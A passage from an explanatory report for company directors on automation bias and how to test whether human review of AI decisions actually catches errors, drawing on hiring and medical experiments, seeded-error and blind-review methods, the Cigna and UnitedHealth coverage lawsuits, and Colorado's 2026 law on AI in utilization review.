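People followed biased advice much more closely in an online American experiment with 528 participants, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications, which let the researchers discard the answers of people who weren't paying attention.

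In a hiring experiment, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally when they had no AI advice or neutral AI advice. The researchers then simulated AI advice with a moderate bias, modelled on that of real language models. For well-paid jobs, this AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates for these jobs, 90% of participants' choices favoured white candidates, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, 91% favoured non-white candidates.

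Distrust of the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. In that last condition, participants who rated its advice as poor still shifted by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no clear difference either.

The experiment made it easy to agree with the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so nobody had to reject a better one to follow its recommendations, and choosing three people out of four meant favouring one group. Each participant also saw only one set of recommendations at each level of bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Recruiters see more cases, but those who review one vacancy at a time may find a pattern similarly hard to notice.

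### Doctors with wrong advice

It is hard to say when a reviewer of a hiring decision has made a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people often disagree about what a fair outcome would have been, which makes it hard to prove that a machine misled anyone. Diagnoses are easier to judge right or wrong, so much of the best evidence on reviewers comes from medicine.

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the errors lowered the doctors' scores by 14 percentage points,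 after statistical adjustment. The doctors who received the altered advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group.

Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did it, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point loss is also an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the loss in those averaged about 28 points.

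The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that suggests they would have. Correct advice helped those professionals a great deal, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been with no advice.

The most dramatic figures come from an older study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

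| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A great deal | 82% | 46% |

The study shows that even very experienced people can give up a correct judgement once they trust a system. It doesn't show how many errors radiologists miss at work, because a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong as often as the one in the study.

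Several experiments published in 2026 found smaller effects:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' performance improved with AI overall, and wrong advice led them into an error at a rate of about 7%.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at the West Point military academy at 3.9%.
- In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

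These percentages aren't comparable, because each study counted something different. A board should therefore distrust any single figure for how often people defer to AI.

Most of this research used AI models that are now out of date. Since the researchers usually planted the errors themselves, a better model might not have changed the results. But better models make fewer mistakes, and reviewers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

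### Reviewers who corrected the system

Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which reports to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has helped them by scoring the risk to the children from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how trained staff responded to these real errors.

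The staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been good, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and only 15% of the others.

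Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so following them was often harmless. The staff also investigated most of the cases that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Even so, the staff were clearly using information besides the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was because the staff could check the county's original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. A recruiter who sees only a name and a score has neither advantage.

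More recent evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters contact suitable candidates for employers. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each one, an AI system recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could either look at them or ignore them and search the CV database by hand. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, much like an adverse impact ratio:

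| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if recruiters had simply contacted its top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched | 0.85 |

When recruiters chose from the AI's list, their selections had a ratio of 0.79, an improvement on the list itself. The candidates they then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88, which raised the overall ratio. A reviewer who can only accept or reject listed names can't add a woman the system left out.

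The recruiters decided when to use the AI, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The study also doesn't show whom the employers hired, and Kaya works for Jobindex. But these were real recruiters, who viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy with names and photos hidden. The participants in the Washington experiment had four minutes to review five CVs that deliberately signalled race.

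A hospital trial also found little sign of blind copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical test couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't pasting in the chatbot's conclusions, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

### Whether people and AI do better together

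*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether a person and an AI system will catch each other's mistakes, as managers often assume. It expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared.

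People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (−0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
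|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while those who are bad at the task override the AI at the wrong moments.

The experiments varied widely, and most took place outside real workplaces. They measured things like accuracy, so they can't settle whether a reviewer makes decisions fairer. Still, the finding casts doubt on review as a permanent safeguard. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so it probably now outperforms human reviewers on more tasks than it did then. On those tasks, an ordinary reviewer may make decisions less accurate overall.

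### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The second error is often harder to avoid because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the planted errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it missed something.

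Trust tends to grow with use. A reviewer has little reason to check case 201 when the system has been right 200 times, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that failures may be too rare to correct that trust. Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, fits that explanation. So does Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, as described by Kaya and Bogers. Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

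A reviewer can't check a document without time to open it, but it is less clear whether time pressure also makes reviewers rely more on automated advice. Earlier studies found that it does. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong automated advice more often, although the resulting errors may have been more severe. The experiment recorded few such errors, so it could easily have missed a difference.

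Disagreeing with a system can also have drawbacks for the reviewer. In Allegheny County, staff investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, partly because declining to investigate now required a supervisor's approval. The Joint Research Centre found a subtler drawback when it interviewed 13 of its participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

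People may lose the skill to disagree if they seldom decide anything alone. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats this as a long-term risk rather than a measured effect, but there are reasons to take it seriously. In a small simulation of breast cancer risk assessment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that doctors with more training were much less likely to be misled. If AI takes over the routine cases on which junior staff used to learn, there may be fewer well-trained doctors in ten years.

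Finally, people may accept a system's advice when it fits a prejudice and override it when it doesn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A neutral score can then lead to unequal treatment, and reviewing the software alone would not reveal the cause. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, however, participants' own preferences influenced their choices no more with AI than without it.

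### What improved review in tests

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the experiment with doctors, is the best test of a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six again contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The lights would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

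Other results are suggestive, though most of them didn't isolate the cause:

| Condition | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience | 27 radiologists | 46% correct despite wrong advice, compared with 20% for beginners |
| Original records and practice without the tool | Child-welfare staff | Investigated 57% of cases marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked cases |
| Freedom to search beyond the AI's list | Jobindex recruiters | A ratio of 0.88 for candidates they found themselves, compared with 0.79 from the list |
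| A test of unconscious racial associations beforehand | 528 people online | About 13% more choices that went against stereotypes, but no single comparison was statistically significant |
| Explanations or confidence scores | 106 experiments | No significant difference on average |

The last row will surprise managers who have paid for software that explains its advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that helps explain the result. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Otherwise it can just make the advice more persuasive. For example, a recruiter can check "Rejected because the licence number is missing" by looking at the form, but "Rejected for low adaptability" gives her nothing to check.

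The same research finds that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Deciding first takes longer, and it may also lead people to ignore good advice. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose that reviewers of important decisions should also write down their reasons in their own words. That would at least leave a record, but a busy reviewer could paste the same sentence into every file.

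### The dispute over human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an influential 2022 critique, the scholar Ben Green argued that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt flawed systems and then avoid responsibility for the harm. He wanted to shift the burden to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

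In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to companies. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it reassures people without specifying what the human does or whether that has any effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Allegheny County, where staff limited the damage from wrong scores. If the county had automated the decision, those scores would have determined which children got a visit. On this view, any system will sometimes fail in ways its makers didn't foresee, so organisations should keep human reviewers to notice the faults, and give them better information and real freedom to disagree.

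Others defend human review even where it doesn't improve accuracy. A person can listen to an applicant's circumstances, give reasons the applicant can challenge, and take responsibility for the answer. Someone who loses her home because of a decision may reasonably feel that a person should have considered her case. Critics reply that a reviewer in name only does none of this. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that biased AI advice also harms the reviewer, whose decisions may no longer reflect her own values and reasons.

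These positions conflict less than they seem to. The experiments support Green's view that an organisation can't assume its reviewers will catch discrimination, and EU Policy Lab (2025) reached the same conclusion from the Joint Research Centre's study. Allegheny County and Jobindex show that review can work, but staff in both places had information that didn't depend on the AI. The argument from dignity is strongest for hearing people's objections. An organisation can do this well even if its reviewers are poor at finding errors in a list of scores, but the dignity argument doesn't excuse it from testing the system itself.

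### Questions for directors

| Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes this decision best: our reviewers, the system, or both together? | A comparison on the same past cases, including results for each protected group | "People and AI complement each other" |
| What can our reviewers find out that the system doesn't know? | Named records, or a conversation with the person affected | "They use their judgement" |
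| Which decisions do reviewers make before they see the system's advice? | A list, with the reasons for choosing those decisions | "They're free to ignore the advice" |
| How much more work is it to disagree than to agree? | The steps and minutes for each, timed on real cases | "Nobody has complained" |
| How do new reviewers learn to do the job without the system? | The number of cases each one decides alone in a year | "The system guides them" |
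| Would we still use this system if the reviewers caught none of its mistakes? | Test results for the system alone, and an estimate of the harm it would do | "That's why we have a human in the loop" |

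## Testing whether a company's own human review works

A company can't learn from published experiments how well its own reviewers catch a system's mistakes, and it has no standard measure to use. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that technical researchers measure faults such as bias and invented facts, but that governance researchers measure neither human oversight nor redress. The company therefore has to test its own reviewers, and it can start by calculating a simple ratio.

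### Whether the reviewers have enough time

Suppose a US health insurer uses a system that recommends whether to pay or refuse each of 10,000 claims a month. A careful review takes six minutes, so reviewing every claim takes 1,000 hours. The insurer has two reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for this work, which gives them 1.4 minutes per claim. If its policy promises a careful review of every claim, it would need nine reviewers.

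The six-minute figure for a careful review should come from timing competent reviewers on a mixed batch of real claims, with the documents open. Otherwise a manager can declare that a careful review takes 1.4 minutes.

An average can also hide how reviewers divide their time. If the two reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the 1,000 hardest claims, they have about 29 seconds for each of the other 9,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing the median review time with the time available, and watching the length of the queue. This conceptual paper is about software security and reports no new experiment, but its measures suit insurance claims too.

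Computer logs measure these times only roughly. A claim left open over lunch looks like an hour of careful reading, and a reviewer who reads twenty files and then signs them all off together looks careless. Even accurate times show only that reviewers could have done the work properly.

### What the override rate hides

Companies often cite their override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, as evidence that review is real. It depends on three quantities:

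- *e*, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- *s*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct
- *f*, the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change

Reviewers change some wrong outputs and some right ones, so the override rate is *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs they missed and the right outputs they wrongly changed, so the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

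If the system gets 8% of the 10,000 claims wrong, it produces 800 wrong outputs and 9,200 right ones. Three teams of reviewers might deal with them like this:

| | Team 1: *s* = 25%, *f* = 1% | Team 2: *s* = *f* = 5% | Team 3: *s* = *f* = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 200 | 40 | 64 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 92 | 460 | 736 |
| Total overrides | 292 | 500 | 800 |
| Errors remaining | 692 | 1,220 | 1,472 |

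Team 2 overrides the system more often than Team 1 but leaves far more errors, even more than the 800 the insurer would have had with no review. Team 3's override rate matches the system's error rate, which would look ideal on a dashboard, but its reviewers do no better than if they chose claims at random.

A board that knew only that Team 1 had made 292 overrides could not tell how good the team's review was, because the number of remaining errors could be anywhere from 508, if every change was right, to 1,092, if every change was wrong.

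Review reduces errors only if *es* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the system is wrong 8% of the time, reviewers must be more than 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. Team 1 easily meets this condition. But if the supplier cuts the system's error rate to 3% and the team works exactly as before, the reviewers will correct 75 of the 300 errors and spoil 97 right outputs. That leaves 322 errors, slightly more than the system would have made alone. An insurer should therefore test its reviewers again after a major update, even one that improves the system.

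The model applies to yes-or-no decisions, where changing a wrong output always corrects it. It also counts all errors equally. The insurer should do the calculation separately for refusals and payments, because a patient who goes without treatment usually loses much more than an insurer that pays a bill it didn't owe.

An override rate of zero justifies an investigation if the system is known to make mistakes. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who never overrides such a system is not reviewing, regardless of what is written in the process document. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator recommended that monitoring reports flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report. To learn more than it can from the override rate, the insurer needs cases for which it knows the right answer.

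### Planting known errors

In a seeded-error test, a company places known wrong outputs among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. The insurer could run one as follows:

1. Two specialists choose 60 old claims that the insurer should clearly have paid.
2. Someone gives each claim a new number and current dates, and changes the system's recommendation to a refusal with a plausible reason.
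3. The claims enter the ordinary queue over a month, so that they make up only 0.6% of it.
4. A person outside the review team keeps the list and intercepts each decision before it can affect a real patient.
5. That person counts how many of the 60 refusals the reviewers reversed.

If the reviewers catch 15 of the 60, the catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 37%. For Team 1, that range means about 596 to 764 remaining errors a month. Catching 150 of 600 would narrow the interval to 22% to 29%. The small test shows that reviewers miss most errors, but it can't fairly rank the two reviewers. If one caught 10 of 30 and the other 5 of 30, the difference could easily be due to chance.

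The test also needs many outputs that are known to be right. If reviewers see 60 of these and change none, the true value of *f* could still be nearly 5%, which would mean about 450 right outputs wrongly changed each month. Reviewers would have to see about 300 and change none before the company could be reasonably confident that *f* is below 1%.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. A planted refusal for a missing signature is easy to spot when the signature is on the first page. The system's own mistakes may be harder to catch because they tend to involve unusual cases that also confuse people. Ghanem suggests dividing the rate at which reviewers miss the system's own errors by the rate at which they miss independently planted ones. If they miss 90% of the system's errors and 75% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.2. Even a ratio this close to 1 can matter, because catching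 only 10% of the system's errors would leave Team 1 with 812 errors, more than it would have with no review.

Managers and reviewers can also game the test. A manager who wants a good result can choose obvious errors or announce the month of the test. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted claims from an odd number format and warn each other. It is fair to tell reviewers that tests take place, but somebody outside their department should choose the errors and replace them regularly. Comparing the time spent on planted and ordinary claims also helps. If reviewers spend five minutes on the planted claims and one on the rest, they have probably spotted the test.

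The result can help the insurer decide how to use its 240 reviewer hours. Reviewers could skim all 10,000 claims or read 2,400 carefully. A random 2,400 would contain about 192 errors, and reviewers would correct about 115 of them if careful reading catches 60%. Skimming is therefore better only if it catches more than about 14% of the 800 errors in all 10,000 claims. Ghanem expects that at high volumes, auditing a sample will usually catch more errors than approving every case, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. The unread decisions would also be automated, which has legal consequences.

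### Reviewing cases blind

In a blind second review, another qualified person uses the original documents to decide a random sample of cases, without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. This tests reviewers on the system's real mistakes and gives an estimate of how many mistakes the system makes.

A sample of 500 claims takes 50 hours at six minutes each. If the system is wrong about 8% of them, the sample contains about 40 errors. If the first reviewers had corrected 10 of these, the catch rate would again be 25%, but with an interval of roughly 14% to 40%.

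The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If she gets 5% of claims wrong, she will disagree with the system on 38 of its 40 errors, but also on 23 of the 460 claims it got right. More than a third of the disagreements would be her mistakes, so a third person should settle them without knowing which answer came from the system.

That still misses cases where everyone makes the same mistake. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people trained alike make similar mistakes. Two doctors who learned the same outdated coverage policy would also make the same mistakes. At least some of the second reviewers should come from outside the company.

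A company can spoil a blind review by leaving the first reviewer's notes in the file, or by sampling only files that somebody had opened. It can also dismiss disagreements between reviewers as "differences of professional judgement". Some disagreements are differences of judgement, particularly in hiring, but a high rate of them is still worth reporting to the board because it means the outcome depends on which reviewer a person gets.

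### Recording a judgement first

The insurer can also hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has written down her own. This reduces over-reliance on the system and leaves a record of how often its advice changes her mind.

For example, a reviewer might disagree with the system on 60 of 500 claims and then switch to its answer on 45 of those 60. Switching improved her decisions overall if the system was right on 40 of the 45, but made them worse if it was right on only ten. The insurer needs the planted errors or the blind review to know which happened.

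Ghanem recommends tracking the share of decisions that have such a record, and how often the first judgement disagrees with the system. Both figures are easy to fake. If 90% of claims should be paid, a reviewer who writes "pay" every time without reading anything will be right 90% of the time. She might also see the recommendation on another screen before she writes. Someone should check whether her first judgements vary and come with specific reasons, and check the system's logs to see whether she opened the documents beforehand.

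The extra step takes time, so the insurer may want to use it for a random 5% of claims, or for every refusal of expensive treatment.

### Counting successful appeals

Appeal results are the most readily available evidence, since the company already has them. They are also easy to misread, because people who appeal are not a random sample of everyone the company refused.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the US government's own health coverage for older people. In 2023 they refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed roughly 307,000 refusals, just under 10% of the total.

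The share of refusals that were mistakes is unknown. It may be lower than 80%, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It may also be higher than 10%, because about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many of those patients were too ill, confused or discouraged to object.

An insurer may reverse a decision that was correct on the information available at the time, for example because a doctor sent a missing test result only with the appeal. The insurer should therefore record why each appeal succeeded, and separate new evidence from evidence already in the file. If most successful appeals rely on documents the first reviewer already had, the first review is probably failing.

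A company can test its human review by reopening 200 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed and deciding them again. If 30 turn out to be wrong, about 15% of all unchallenged refusals probably are too, and the company owes those 30 people a correction straight away. This is a better test than counting reversals, because a company can lower that count by making appeals harder or by recording a successful appeal as a "resubmission".

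### Cigna and the PxDx system

Two lawsuits against American health insurers concern whether the companies' own human review works, a question these tests would help answer. Neither has gone to trial, so much of what people say about them is still allegation.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica cited documents for this, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. If the figure is right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total. At six minutes per request, they would have spent 30,000 hours.

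Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna's coverage policy accepts for the procedure billed. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that doctors rejected mismatched claims in batches without opening patients' files, although Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

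In its summary of the case in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and ProPublica's article misleading. It says that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims and sends the others to medical directors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. It adds that patients receive the reasons in a letter and can appeal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

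In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so his ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure. He did decide one point on evidence, in Cigna's favour. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, had never had a claim go through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this.

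Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim relies partly on a state rule that only a licensed physician or other competent professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on August 24. By then only two named plaintiffs remained. Both sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients by October 29, 2026, and to let arguments on that request continue into March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

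Nobody has publicly asked Cigna the board's questions, so we can only infer what the answers would have revealed. A director who asked how many refusals each doctor signed in a month, and how long each took, would have received either a figure like ProPublica's or a better one that Cigna could now use in its defence. The time alone would not show whether the review worked, because checking a code against a list may take only seconds. A more useful test would be to check the patients' files for 200 random PxDx refusals and count how many of the refused treatments were medically necessary. A count near zero would mean that quick approval did little harm, while a count of 60 would mean that the doctors' signatures were not protecting patients.

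### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The other case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of further care the patient will need. naviHealth built the tool. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth for roughly $2.5 billion and has used the tool since July 2019. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's.

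Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement.

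The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if the allegation is true, we can infer almost nothing from it about how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. But a company that knew it was losing nine appeals in ten would have had a strong reason to reopen a sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

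Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. A target like this would make the override rate useless as evidence of whether human review works.

UnitedHealth disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs asked who had developed the tool, the company objected that the question rested on that "faulty premise". No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth uses the tool this way.

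Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that Judge John Tunheim let part of the case proceed in February 2025. He held that federal Medicare law blocked several of the state-law claims, but not the claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The company's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

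UnitedHealth wanted the court to begin with the narrow issue of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to disclose much more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on:

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
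- the savings that UnitedHealth expected on this type of care when it bought naviHealth
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last
- the oversight of nH Predict by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, whose members the company must name
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims

UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the tool's source code or data. The list is useful to directors because it shows what a court considers relevant to whether people or software made the decisions. The order also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase doesn't prove that the added refusals were wrong, but a director who saw it would have had good reason to ask for a blind review.

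The dispute has since turned to procedure. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

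If the reports of the 1% target are accurate, a director who had asked UnitedHealth whether any staff target depended on the tool's predictions would probably have learned of it. This is again an inference, and it would be another to assume that the board would have acted on the answer.

In both lawsuits, the plaintiffs point to documents in which the insurer told customers that medical staff would decide, and neither case depends on a law about AI. A company that makes such a promise should compare the wording with what its reviewers do, because a court may later do the same.

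### Colorado's law on AI in coverage decisions

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires human approval of some refusals when health insurers, or companies that work for them, use AI in utilization review, the process of deciding whether treatment is necessary and covered. The governor approved the bill in June, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, subject to the state's referendum procedure.

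Under the act, an insurer may not refuse coverage as medically unnecessary solely on an AI system's output. A licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional must review and approve the refusal, and must be competent to judge the specific clinical issues. Someone must also check the plan's terms of coverage. AI may still assist with reviews and speed up approvals.

The AI system must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances where they apply, and may not rely solely on data about groups. A tool that reported only the average stay for people with a broken leg would break this rule. A tool that also used the patient's age and condition might comply, even if its estimate came from data on millions of other patients.

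Insurers must keep audit logs and periodically review the system's performance. They must also tell the state where in the process they use AI, what qualifications the reviewers have, and whether a person must approve refusals. But the act does not define an adequate review, set a minimum time for one, or require insurers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A doctor who approved a refusal every few seconds could still appear in the disclosure as a qualified reviewer. The act may also have little effect on cases like Lokken's, because federal law overrides many state rules on Medicare Advantage plans.

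Requiring human review only for refusals makes the workload more realistic. If the insurer with 10,000 claims lets its system pay 8,000 of them automatically, its two reviewers have 2,000 proposed refusals to read. At six minutes each, that takes 200 of their 240 hours.

### Questions for directors

| Question | Evidence in a sound answer | Signs of an evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours would careful review take each month, and how many do we have? | Timed cases, the monthly volume, and the median and shortest review times | "Reviewers take as long as they need" |
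| How many planted errors did our reviewers catch? | The numbers planted and caught, the confidence interval, and how many right outputs they spoiled | "They override 5% of outputs" |
| Who chose the planted errors, and how do they compare with the system's real mistakes? | A tester outside the department, and results from a blind second review | "The review team tests itself" |
| How many of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong? | A random sample that someone reopened and decided again | "Hardly anyone appeals" |
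| Does anyone's pay, target or appraisal depend on agreeing with the system? | The written targets, and the records of staff who often disagreed | "We encourage independent judgement" |
| What have we told customers about who makes the decision? | The wording of the contract, next to a traced case | "Our lawyers approved the wording" |
| What result would make us stop relying on this review? | A catch rate set before the test, and the name of the person who must act on it | "We'd have to look at it in context" |

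## Making sure the board gets reliable answers

An insurer can plant 60 errors among its claims, find that its reviewers catch only 15, and still tell its board that human review works well. This can happen without anyone lying, because the result passes through several people before it reaches the directors, and each has a reason to shorten or soften it. A board therefore needs ways to check the answers it gets.

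### How a good question gets a bad answer

The executive who runs a system usually answers the board's questions about it. She knows it best, but she may also have proposed it, and her bonus may depend on the savings it produces. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight.

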